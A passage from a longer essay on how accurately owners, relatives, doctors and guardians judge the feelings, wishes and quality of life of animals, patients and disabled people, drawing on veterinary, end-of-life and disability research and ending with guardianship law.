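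Still, considering a dog's surroundings is usually sensible. A dog that has just been offered a treat probably is pleased, and the students went wrong because the experimenters had made the surroundings misleading. In ordinary life, relying on the surroundings is most dangerous when the cause of a dog's distress is out of sight. Someone who looks mainly at the scene could easily miss a toothache in a dog surrounded by toys. Oliver may also be unusually hard to read. Zsófia Virányi, who studies dog cognition in Vienna, told Science News that floppy-eared dogs are harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears, and that one dog can't support conclusions about dogs in general.

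The second study, *Paw-spective shift* (Molinaro and Wynne, 2025), tested whether people's own moods affect how they read dogs' feelings. Cheerful people tend to see other people's faces as happier, and Molinaro and Wynne expected the same with dogs. They ran two experiments, each with 300 students. The students looked at seven pictures chosen to raise their mood, lower it or leave it unchanged, and then rated nine short clips of three dogs against a black background. In the first experiment, the pictures showed people, faces, objects and landscapes. These pictures changed the students' moods a great deal but had no detectable effect on how they rated the dogs.

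In the second experiment the pictures showed dogs, and their effect was the opposite of what Molinaro and Wynne had predicted. Students whom the pictures had cheered up rated the dogs in the clips as less happy than students whom the pictures had saddened did. Perhaps a dog lying on the floor looks happy by comparison to someone who has just seen a dog abandoned by the road, though Molinaro and Wynne doubt that any existing account of such contrasts fits their results. The effect was small, with the type of picture accounting for about 3% of the variation in the students' average ratings. The result also conflicts with the study of Oliver, in which, according to Faunalytics, people in a better mood rated him more positively. A carer's mood may well affect how they read an animal, but these experiments don't settle in which direction.

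Neither study established what the dogs felt. In both, the researchers assumed a dog was happy or unhappy based on what they or its owner had put in front of it, and the students judged Oliver the same way.

Studies disagree about whether experience with dogs helps people read them. *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs* found that experienced people were better at recognising fear, but in the study of Oliver, people with more experience of dogs were less likely to notice negative states. In *An adapted qualitative behavioural assessment of dogs facial expressions*, 22 behaviourists described ten videos without knowing what the dogs were supposed to be feeling, and generally separated the frightened dogs from the frustrated ones. However, *Visual perception of emotion cues in dogs* argues that agreement among experts can be circular. If experts choose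 the videos of "happy" dogs using a shared idea of what a happy dog looks like, other people who share that idea will score well whether or not it is true.

### The guilty look

Many owners say that their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong. It lowers its head, avoids their eyes and slinks away. In *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested whether the look shows that the dog has misbehaved, which she could check without knowing what the dog felt.

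Horowitz filmed 14 dogs whose owners told them not to eat a treat and then left the room. She varied what the owners believed had happened, so that some scolded a dog that had obeyed. The dogs didn't show more of the guilty look when they had eaten the treat, but they did when their owners scolded them. Scolding had the greatest effect on dogs that had obeyed.

Dogs may still feel guilt, since Horowitz tested only whether the guilty look is a sign of it. But an owner who takes the look as proof of guilt will have trouble discovering the mistake, because scolding an innocent dog makes it look guiltier, which makes the owner more confident. A parent who guesses wrong about why a baby is crying soon finds out, because the baby keeps crying. Living with an animal for years improves your judgement only if its reactions can show you that you were wrong.

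### Owners of flat-faced dogs

It is easier to check whether a dog has trouble breathing than whether it feels guilty. Breeders have given pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs such short faces that the soft tissue inside often blocks the airway. Vets call the resulting illness brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome and can grade it by listening to a dog before and after a few minutes' exercise.

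Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, surveyed 2,168 owners of these three breeds online. Owners answered questions about noisy or difficult breathing in various situations, and their answers were combined into a score out of 40. Earlier work had linked a score of 8 or more to clinically relevant obstruction, and 39.1% of the dogs reached it. Yet only 17.9% of all the owners said yes when asked directly whether their dog had a breathing problem. Even if all of those owners had high-scoring dogs, at least 54% of the high-scoring dogs had owners who did not report a problem.

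No vet examined these dogs. The score came from the owners' answers, so the owners had noticed the signs and reported them a few questions earlier. A dog with a blocked airway may sleep sitting up or with a toy in its mouth, which helps keep the airway open, and Packer and colleagues suspect that owners find this cute. Only 2.7% of owners said their dog had a problem with sleeping. About 71% rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible.

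*A solution right under our nose* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which did include a veterinary examination, found a similar gap. Three of the 51 pugs in the study were not graded because they had already had airway surgery. The vet judged 24 of the other 48 to be clinically affected and none to have entirely normal breathing. Fifteen of the 51 owners thought that their dog had a breathing problem, but when the researchers scored the owners' answers about particular signs, 26 of the 51 dogs reached the threshold of 8. At least for the group as a whole, the owners' reports of signs were broadly in line with the vet's findings, while their overall judgements were far too optimistic. Asking owners about particular signs, such as how often the dog gasps, would therefore be more useful than asking whether the dog is all right.

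Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*, surveyed 452 owners of French bulldogs. About 56% said the breed was less healthy than other breeds, but 64% said their own dog was healthier than other French bulldogs, and only 8% said it was less healthy. Some of the 64% were probably right, since healthy dogs may have been over-represented in the survey. But Packer and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a much larger group, and it is hard to believe that both surveys happened to miss the sick dogs.

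### Ignorance, affection or a stake in the breed

Owners who hear their dog struggling to breathe but say nothing is wrong may not realize that the dog is unwell. They may also be too fond of the dog to admit it, or have their own reasons for thinking well of the breed.

Ignorance explains some mistakes about pets. Proschowsky and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which a third of owners underestimated how fat their obese dogs were. After a short course, they could judge a dog's condition about as well as veterinary staff. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain mistakes about breathing in the same way. More than half of the Danish owners already thought that breathing problems were a serious issue for French bulldogs in general. In Britain, teaching people about the syndrome improved their understanding, but many still regarded its signs as normal.

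Affection may distort people's judgement too. Proschowsky and colleagues cite evidence that more attached owners take a more flattering view of their pets. But Packer and colleagues cite a study in which strongly attached owners took their pets to the vet more often and were more likely to follow the vet's advice regardless of cost. The Danish owners were also quick to act on other illnesses. Over 90% of those whose dogs had back trouble or allergies had consulted a vet, compared with 60% of those who reported breathing problems. Cost may partly explain the difference, because the main treatment for a blocked airway is surgery. But if affection kept owners from noticing illness, they should have overlooked back trouble as well.

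Owners also have a stake in the breed. They chose it, often for its face, and 81% of the Danish owners who planned to get another dog expected to get another French bulldog. If they accepted that the dog has trouble breathing because of its face, they would have to wonder whether they should have bought it. Packer and colleagues think that owners avoid this discomfort by attributing the breed's problems to other people's dogs. Show judges have a more obvious interest. In another Swedish survey, most judges agreed at least partly that it is essential to follow the breed standard even when it is linked to poor health, while owners, breeders and vets mostly disagreed.

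In a Danish study, 79% of the owners who wanted another French bulldog would prefer a puppy whose parents had passed a breathing test, but only 29% of those with an untested dog were likely to have it tested. This could be avoidance, though vets use the test mainly to decide which dogs should breed, so the owner of a neutered pet has little reason to get it done.

The most likely explanation is that owners compare their dog with others of its breed. Most pugs snort, so a snorting pug sounds normal to someone who spends time with other pugs. In Packer's survey, the owners who recognised a problem had dogs with more severe signs, as one would expect if people notice only what is worse than usual for the breed. A vet who has listened to hundreds of spaniels and terriers has a better basis for comparison. Affection and a stake in the breed probably make owners slower to adopt the vet's standard,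 but surveys of volunteers from breed groups on Facebook can't show how much each contributes.

For owners of flat-faced dogs, knowing what is good for the animal is not wholly independent of caring about it. The owners in these surveys were devoted to their dogs, and some may have understood their dogs' breathing less well because of that devotion.

### Better ways to detect pain and mood

Researchers have had more success where they know what has happened to an animal and can check their reading against it. One method is the grimace scale, in which an observer looks at a photograph of a mouse's face and scores several features, such as tightened eyes and pulled-back ears, as absent, moderate or obvious. Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and their colleagues published the first such scale in 2010. Mice scored higher after an injection of dilute acid into the belly, and morphine lowered their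 scores. The researchers knew which mice had received the acid and which the morphine, so they didn't have to rely on people agreeing about what pain looks like.

Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019) report in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* that laboratories now routinely use grimace scales. But these scales were designed for pain, and nobody has properly investigated whether they also work for the milder discomforts of housing and handling, so a mouse with a relaxed face may still be bored or lonely.

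Cognitive bias tests measure mood. People who are anxious or depressed tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous, and Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl reported in 2004 that rats seem to do something similar. They taught rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another to avoid an unpleasant noise. Then they played tones in between. Rats living in unpredictable conditions, with changes such as damp bedding or an unfamiliar cage mate, were slower to press the lever for tones close to the one that meant food, as if they were less hopeful of getting any.

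A rat that had only lost its appetite might also have been slow, so this result isn't conclusive on its own. Later experiments help because they produced the opposite change. Jirkof and colleagues report that rats made more optimistic choices after an experimenter tickled them, or when they had more interesting cages. The test has practical drawbacks. Training can take a very long time and usually involves punishment, and both the punishment and the handling may alter the mood the test is supposed to measure.

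These methods are generally better at detecting misery than contentment. In *Modifying the attention bias test to assess the emotional state of dogs*, Molinaro, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that dogs in a negative condition paced more and stayed near the exit, but dogs in positive and neutral conditions behaved much more alike. Jirkof and colleagues describe the same imbalance in research on rodents. A carer using the best available tests could often tell that an animal was suffering, but would find it harder to tell a happy animal from one in a neutral state.

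Software can now read some of these signs too. Jirkof and colleagues report that a program scoring the faces of black mice had reached 99% accuracy by 2019. In 2025 Marcelo Feighelstein and colleagues compared a program with four veterinary experts, using recordings of 48 sheep before and after surgery. The program was better at telling which recordings came from after surgery when both judged only the sheep's faces, and did about as well as the experts when they scored the sheep's whole behaviour. The program had no body and had never been in pain, but it had learned from recordings known to be from before or after surgery.

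Most emotions have no equivalent of the surgeon's record to check people's judgements against. Baek, Cao and Blackwell (2026), in *CREMD*, a dataset for teaching computers to recognise dogs' emotions, acknowledge that the field has no standard way to establish what a dog feels. Their labels come from crowds of human viewers. A program that learned to match these labels perfectly might also learn to rely on things around the dog, such as a vacuum cleaner.

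### Treating animals against their wishes

People often misread animals, but they can still serve an animal's interests when they overrule it, and veterinary medicine is the clearest evidence of this. Parvovirus causes vomiting and bloody diarrhoea and kills many unvaccinated puppies. A puppy being vaccinated against it for the first time knows only that a stranger is holding it still and that something sharp has gone into its neck. If a large dog's stomach fills with gas and twists, the dog will usually die within hours unless a surgeon untwists it. Most dogs survive if the surgeon is quick, but the dog may bite anyone who touches its belly. In both cases the vet should carry on, and hardly anyone who cares about dogs would disagree.

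In these cases the vet can be badly wrong about how frightened the dog is and still make the right decision, because the alternative to a few minutes of fear or some days of soreness is a painful death. The choice of a theory of well-being hardly matters either. A hedonist would count the pain avoided and the years of pleasure gained, and a desire theorist could point out that the dog already wants the pain in its belly to stop. The vet overrules the dog about how to stop that pain, because the dog can't connect the operation with the relief.

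The vet's knowledge also comes from many other animals. As with babies' sleeping positions, watching one puppy would not have been enough, because seeing it stay healthy after a vaccination doesn't show that the vaccine protected it. Researchers had to compare vaccinated animals with unvaccinated ones, and anyone can check their results, including people who don't profit from selling vaccines.

Other treatments lack some of these features. A vet who docks a puppy's tail to suit a breed standard may be just as skilled as the surgeon who untwists a stomach, but the puppy usually gains nothing from it. Treating an old dog's cancer might give it four more months but require a frightening journey every week. The vet can estimate the four months from the records of other dogs. Whether they are worth having depends partly on how frightened this dog is and how much it still enjoys the days in between,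 which the vet and the owner have to judge by watching the dog.

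## Comparisons of proxies' judgements with people's own

Most people can say which treatments they would accept and how their lives are going, so researchers can compare their answers with those somebody else gives on their behalf. Researchers can't do this with an old dog, because nobody can ask it whether four more months are worth a frightening journey every week. Someone who reports or decides for another person is called a proxy, though doctors often say "surrogate".

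### Predicting which treatment someone would choose

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. To test how well relatives can answer, researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still speak and ask which treatments they would accept. They then describe the same illness to the person's proxy, who predicts the person's answers. In one case, the patient has been in a coma for a few months after a major stroke and can't breathe without a machine, and the doctor thinks they are unlikely ever to wake. The question is whether the person would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

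*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reviews 16 such studies. Together, they collected 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 scenarios from 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment that the patient would need to stay alive. The proxies correctly predicted the patients' answers about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

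The two most popular ideas for making proxies more accurate seemed not to work. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and proxies who had discussed the patient's wishes with them did no better than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors did even worse, although they presumably knew far more about comas.

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the proxies with a crude rule based on opinion surveys of Americans, which used no information about the individual patient. The rule assumed that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where both could be tested, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were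 easier.

So proxies, who had often known the patient for decades, did no better on average than a rule based on opinion polls. But the proxies and the rule may have been wrong about different patients. The rule will be wrong about anyone who would want treatment in a permanent coma, whereas a relative might know that the patient's religion forbids forgoing treatment. A helper with both kinds of information might do better than either, and some researchers hope to build AI systems that combine them.

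Later studies have found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which proxies predicted what someone would want in dementia or a similar condition. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. The evidence on whether discussing wishes beforehand improves accuracy was more mixed than in the earlier review. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high when the patient had talked to the proxy in detail about the end of life. In a 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, when patients had discussed their wishes, proxies were unsure less often but wrong just as often.

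Perhaps these conversations don't help much because the people having them are picturing different illnesses. In a study of 14 pairs in Clayton's review, all the proxies who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be luck, but testing a larger group would be cheap.

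Proxies are also more confident than they should be. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compares what 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners themselves said. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% matched their partner's answer exactly. They were good at predicting whether their partner cared about being free of pain, which nearly everybody does. But 42% were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, and people who thought they knew their partner's wishes were wrong about this as often as those who didn't.

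Proxies did best on life-prolonging treatment for patients with little hope of recovery, where 81% were right. But about 95% of the people in the study would refuse such treatment, so a stranger who assumed that everyone would refuse it would probably have done better.

A proxy's decision can differ from a patient's wishes for reasons other than not knowing them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Five said they had gone by the patient's best interests and hadn't tried to work out what the patient would have chosen. Hospitals can also fail to act on wishes a patient has expressed. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

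The patient's own answer isn't a perfect standard either. A healthy person who says what they would want after a severe stroke is making a prediction about a life they have never lived, the same difficulty Paul raised about parenthood. If the stroke leaves them in a coma, nobody can ask them again.

### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

Percentages of correct predictions can mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in the emergency department of an American hospital, along with a relative or friend whom each patient had picked as a proxy. None of the patients was there because of a stroke. The researchers asked them to imagine having one and to choose between a drug that dissolves blood clots and no treatment. Then they put the same choice to the proxies:

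| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy said yes | 191 | 4 |
| Proxy said no | 4 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 192 cases out of 200, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a proxy who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

Statisticians use a measure called kappa to correct for agreement that would happen by chance:

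kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often patients and proxies would agree if they were paired at random. Since 97.5% of each group said yes, both members of a random pair would say yes 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of the time and no 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06% of the time, so they would agree in about 95.1% of cases. The real pairs agreed in 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 0 means that the proxies did no better than chance, and 1 means that they were always right.

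Bryant and colleagues used three more scenarios. One offered a choice between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot. The other two offered a choice between the drug and a trial of an experimental treatment. One was an ordinary trial, in which patients had an equal chance of getting either treatment, and the other was an adaptive trial, in which the chances shifted towards whichever treatment was doing better.

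| Choice | Pairs who agreed | Kappa | Patients who gave the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| Drug or procedure | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| Drug or ordinary trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

In all four cases, someone who always gave the more common answer would have been right more often than the proxies. Finding out which answer was more common would require a survey of patients in general, but no acquaintance with the particular patient. The proxies' certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their certainty that the patient had made the same choice at an average of 8.4 for the easiest question and 7.5 for the adaptive trial, where they did no better than chance.

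Bryant and colleagues object that kappa understates agreement here. When almost everybody gives the same answer, random pairs agree so often that real pairs can hardly do better. Another measure of agreement, designed to avoid this problem, gave 0.96 for the first scenario. They are right that the proxies would seldom have given patients the wrong treatment. A stroke patient who wants the drug can be fairly comfortable leaving the decision to his wife.

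But a proxy is supposed to know more about you than a stranger does, and this matters most if your wishes are unusual. Only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug had a proxy who said so, as did only two of the nineteen who would have chosen the procedure. Some proxies may have said what they wanted for themselves, because the researchers read them the scenarios in the same words they used with the patients. Relatives making real decisions may well do the same, since earlier research that Meier and colleagues cite found that proxies often project their own preferences onto the patient.

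### The disability paradox

Proxies also judge how good other people's lives are, and they tend to rate them too low. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 people who had a range of disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) reports that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was excellent or good. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because most outsiders would expect such lives to be bad. It is a paradox only if that expectation is reasonable, and nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not rate their lives so highly.

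Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed 28 stroke survivors and found that some people's ratings of their own health did not match their level of physical disability. Eight had significant physical disabilities but rated their health as good or excellent. One of them, a man in his early sixties, felt he was "winning all the time", and a woman in her late eighties was enjoying the company of her carers. Another seven had hardly any physical disability but rated their health as fair or poor. They often complained of pain, tiredness or worry about the future, which are harder for a visitor to see than a wheelchair. Someone who judged the 28 people's health by how well they could move would have been wrong about more than half of them, although the proportion depends on whom the researchers recruited.

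Doctors share the general public's expectations. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American doctors, 82.4% of whom thought that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without disability. Doctors who had a disability or a disabled relative were just as likely to think so.

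This figure shows less than it seems to. It combines doctors who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse", and a life can be a little worse than average and still be very good. The question was also only a general comparison, covering every kind of disability, including serious mental illness. A doctor could accept that most disabled people enjoy their lives and still think, perhaps correctly, that their lives are somewhat worse on average.

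Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, asked emergency staff at three American trauma centres to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Of the 153 who replied, 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of 128 people who had such injuries and were asked about their own lives. Only 17% of the staff expected their quality of life to be average or better, while 86% of the injured people rated theirs that way. These figures are sometimes confused with Iezzoni's, but her paper cites the survey without repeating them. Gill (1999) quoted the survey in a list of research findings 22 years before Iezzoni's paper came out.

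The two groups in the 1994 survey were not perfectly comparable. Injured people who died early, or who refused treatment because they did not want to live, could not take part. But their absence is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 18% and 92%. The staff's mistake could have had serious consequences, since 41% of them thought that efforts to resuscitate people with these injuries were too aggressive.

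*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) gives two explanations for such mistakes. When people imagine being disabled, they think about the parts of life that would change and forget the parts that would not, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. If you imagine being paralysed, you probably picture the wheelchair and the stairs, not the hours you would spend talking to friends or watching television. People also underestimate how well they would adapt by finding new ways to do things or coming to care about different things.

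Emergency staff have a further disadvantage, because they see people in the first hours after an injury, before most of the adapting has happened. Researchers later asked similar questions of 91 emergency doctors and 89 rehabilitation doctors, who treat people for much longer. The rehabilitation doctors expected a better quality of life after a spinal cord injury. They may have learned this from their patients, or more hopeful doctors may choose to work in rehabilitation.

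False beliefs about disability can affect treatment. Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who assumed that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, so they took skin samples from patients' legs without an anaesthetic. Some patients were in excruciating pain, which the doctors could have found out by asking.

Judgements about quality of life can also affect who gets treatment at all. Stahl (2025), in *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, discusses Michael Hickson, an American man with paralysis, blindness and a brain injury who caught Covid-19 in 2020. His doctors decided not to put him on a ventilator, and he died. His wife recorded a conversation in which a doctor told her that he didn't have much quality of life, and confirmed that this referred to his existing paralysis and brain injury. She thought his life was good. The hospital couldn't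 discuss the case, and a ventilator might not have saved him. But as Stahl points out, the doctors hadn't met him before he came to the hospital, so they were unlikely to know better than his wife what he valued.

Better information about how disabled people feel would not settle every such dispute. In *Surrogate Wars*, Fiester (2024) argues that many doctors and families have different values. A doctor may think that death can be better than life with severe impairment, while a family thinks that every life is worth prolonging. They could agree about how the patient feels and still disagree about whether to use a ventilator.

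### Parents and carers

Parents and carers know the person far better than an emergency doctor, but they also often underestimate the person's quality of life. In 2007 Melanie White-Koning and colleagues compared the answers of 500 European children with cerebral palsy, aged 8 to 12, to their parents' answers about them. The questions covered ten areas of life, such as friends, school and mood. On average, the children rated their lives higher than their parents did in eight of the ten. Parents' and children's answers differed noticeably about 64% of the time.

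Parents under a lot of stress gave particularly low ratings, perhaps because they were partly describing how their own lives felt. But some parents overestimated how good their child's life was compared with the child's own rating, and this was most likely when the child reported severe pain. A parent who sees a cheerful child struggling to walk may worry too much about the walking and too little about pain the child hasn't mentioned.

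Another paper from the same project, by Heather Dickinson and colleagues, compared the children's answers with those of children in general. The two groups rated most areas of life about equally. But around two-fifths of the children in the project could not answer for themselves, mostly because of intellectual disabilities. Only their parents' reports were available, and nobody can tell whether those were wrong in the same way, because research of this kind can test proxies only when people can also answer for themselves.

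Dementia poses the same problem gradually, as people lose the ability to answer. While they still can, they usually rate their quality of life higher than their carers do, and carers who are depressed or exhausted tend to give the lowest ratings. A 2009 study included in Clayton's review looked at 267 pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and their carer. The carers generally knew which values mattered to the person, such as being with family or not being a burden, but they underestimated how much the person cared about 16 of the 24 values listed.

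The carers may be the better judges, because dementia can stop people from noticing how much they have lost. How much an unnoticed loss matters depends on the theory of well-being. If a man with dementia has forgotten that he can no longer drive and spends a happy afternoon in the garden, a hedonist would say that the afternoon was good for him, and that his daughter's sadness about his driving is no evidence against this. On an objective list theory, his daughter may have noticed a real loss that he can't see.

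### Reasons to doubt what people say about their own lives

All these comparisons treat the person's own answer as correct. But the people who rate their lives highly might be using the scale differently, or might have lowered their hopes.

A woman who has been paralysed for ten years might call her life an 8 out of 10 because she is comparing it with other paralysed people's lives. A healthy man who thinks paralysis would be a 3 is comparing it with his own life. They might then agree about what her life is like and differ only in how they use the numbers. Graham notes that people do rate their health relative to others of their own age, but reports evidence that shifting scales can't be the main explanation for the disability paradox.

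Questions about momentary feelings are less open to this problem. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues studied 49 people on dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure that takes several hours three times a week, and 49 healthy people. Several times a day for a week, both groups answered questions on small computers about how they felt. The patients' average mood was about as good as that of the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. Shifting scales also can't easily explain why so many people with spinal cord injuries said they were glad to be alive, because it is hard to see what else they could have meant.

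The worry about lowered hopes is harder to answer, because it applies even if people really are content. Perhaps disabled people who say that their lives are good have stopped wanting what they can't have. Preferences shaped by poor circumstances are called adaptive, and they may be an unreliable guide to a person's good. The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people so used to poverty and mistreatment that they hardly complain and take pleasure in small mercies. Their cheerfulness doesn't show that they have enough to eat. The orphan monk in the discussion of desire theories raises a similar doubt.

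The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled herself, rejects this argument in *The Minority Body* (2016). She thinks a physical disability is a "mere difference", which makes some things harder and may make others better, but doesn't by itself make someone worse off overall. She points out that adapting to something doesn't show that it is bad. People also adapt to having children or moving abroad, and we don't discount their satisfaction for that reason. Gay people in a hostile society may face serious disadvantages and still be glad they are gay, and we don't explain this away as a preference warped by circumstances.

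Barnes argues that to treat disabled people differently, a critic would need an independent reason to think that disability is bad for them. The common intuition that it is bad can't be that reason, because disabled people's testimony is evidence against that intuition.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the testimony without argument. But it doesn't show that the testimony is correct, and sometimes there is an independent reason to doubt what people say. Sen's poor people are malnourished and fall ill, so we can tell that they are worse off than they think. An objective list theorist might similarly argue that blindness removes a valuable kind of experience. Barnes could reply that everyone's life lacks some valuable experiences. Men don't give birth, for instance, and few people think that men's lives are worse overall because of it.

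People who became disabled as adults are also better placed than the orphan monk, because they have lived both kinds of life. They may misremember their earlier life, but the emergency staff had lived only one of the two kinds. Barnes's argument is about physical disability, and it is much harder to apply to profound intellectual disability, where the person may be unable to give any testimony.

The strongest evidence that disability makes a difference to how satisfied people are with their lives comes from disabled people's own reports. In 2007 Richard Lucas used large surveys that questioned the same people in Germany and Britain every year to compare answers from before and after people became disabled. On average, their life satisfaction fell and did not recover much in the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found somewhat more recovery in the British data, but estimated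 that people regained only about 30% to 50% of what they had lost.

Averages like these hide large differences between people. Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, followed 3,724 disabled Australians for up to ten years. About 33% had a high quality of life throughout and 36.5% had a low one, while the rest improved or got worse. People with mental health conditions and people on low incomes were more likely to be in the low group. However, the study's quality-of-life score goes down if someone has difficulty with physical activities. A wheelchair user who loves her life would therefore lose points for using a wheelchair, so we can't tell from the score whether her disability made her life worse.

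How people rate their lives after a spinal cord injury can depend greatly on their circumstances. In *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries*, Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka (2023) found that 87.4% of 103 patients at a hospital in Uganda had a poor quality of life by their own account, almost the reverse of the American result from 1994. Most of the Ugandan patients had no job and no steady income, and 84.5% had medical complications. They had also been injured only 20 months earlier on average, so some may not have finished adapting.

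Barnes can accept most of this evidence. She agrees that becoming disabled is often a hard transition, and that disabled people are often worse off because of poverty, prejudice and buildings they can't get into. It is hard to say how much of the fall in satisfaction would remain without these disadvantages. But the answer hardly matters to a doctor deciding whether to resuscitate somebody, because a person whose satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 7 has lost something but is still very likely to be glad to be alive.

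### Experience, standpoint and intelligence

None of these studies compared a highly intelligent proxy with a much less intelligent patient. Apart from the children and the people with dementia, the proxies and patients were ordinary adults of roughly similar ability. They differed mainly in what they had lived through and what they had at stake. For example, the emergency doctor had never been paralysed, and the wife was not the one in the coma.

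There is a little evidence on whether better-educated proxies predict more accurately, though education is at best a rough guide to intelligence. In Meier's study, people with degrees predicted their partners' wishes no more accurately than people who had left school early. In the 1998 study of 300 pairs, proxies who had finished high school did somewhat better than those who had not. Neither result is much evidence of how well a helper far more capable than any human would do.

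The research supports the weak reading of the argument about intelligence, because doctors' general ability and expert knowledge weren't enough for them to know what patients wanted or how they felt. Doctors have years of training and know what a treatment is likely to do, but they predicted patients' choices less accurately than relatives did and badly misjudged what life is like after a spinal cord injury.

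A much more intelligent helper would not necessarily do equally badly, because some of the proxies' errors were errors of reasoning that better reasoning could correct. The emergency staff could have learned from surveys, without being injured themselves, that most people with spinal cord injuries are glad to be alive. A helper that had read those surveys would be less easily misled by the focusing illusion. It could also notice when it was projecting its own preferences onto somebody else, or when exhaustion was affecting a carer's ratings.

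Such a helper would do well with typical patients, as the crude rule did. It would still need to find out which five of the 200 patients would refuse the drug, and it could not learn that for certain by surveying other people. The easiest way to find out is to ask the patients, and a clever helper can sometimes find a way to ask even those who seem unable to answer. Graham describes a patient whom doctors had presumed for 12 years to be in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. Researchers put him in a brain scanner and asked him to answer questions by imagining one activity for yes and another for no. He knew his own name and where he was, and he told them that he was not in pain and that he liked watching hockey on television.

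## The record of guardianship and supported decision-making

If an old man can no longer manage his money and has to sell his house to pay for care, somebody else needs the legal authority to sell it. In most countries a court can give that authority to a guardian, who may be a relative, a paid professional or a public official. The National Center for State Courts has estimated that about 1.3 million American adults have a guardian.

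Usually a relative, a hospital or a local authority applies to the court, a doctor or psychologist assesses the person, and a judge decides whether to appoint a guardian. A plenary guardian makes nearly all of the person's decisions, often including where they live and which treatments they have. A limited guardian makes only the decisions the judge lists. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses a term that was once standard, argued that limited guardianship could give people more freedom without removing the protection they need.

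### Two legal models

In England and Wales, people make most decisions for those who can't make them themselves without a court appointment. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone looking after a person who can't make a decision may usually make it for them, provided they act in the person's best interests. A care worker doesn't need a judge's permission to help a man with dementia get dressed. The Court of Protection settles serious or disputed cases and can appoint a deputy, who does much the same job as a limited guardian.

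Capacity is a minimum level of competence, assessed separately for each decision. A person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it or communicate a choice. Other people must assume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. They must also try to help the person decide, and can't treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity.

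Once someone falls below the threshold, whoever decides for them must choose what is in their best interests. Parliament didn't define the phrase because, according to the official notes on the Act, it has to cover a wide range of decisions. The decision-maker has to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, along with everything else that is relevant, but doesn't have to do what the person wishes.

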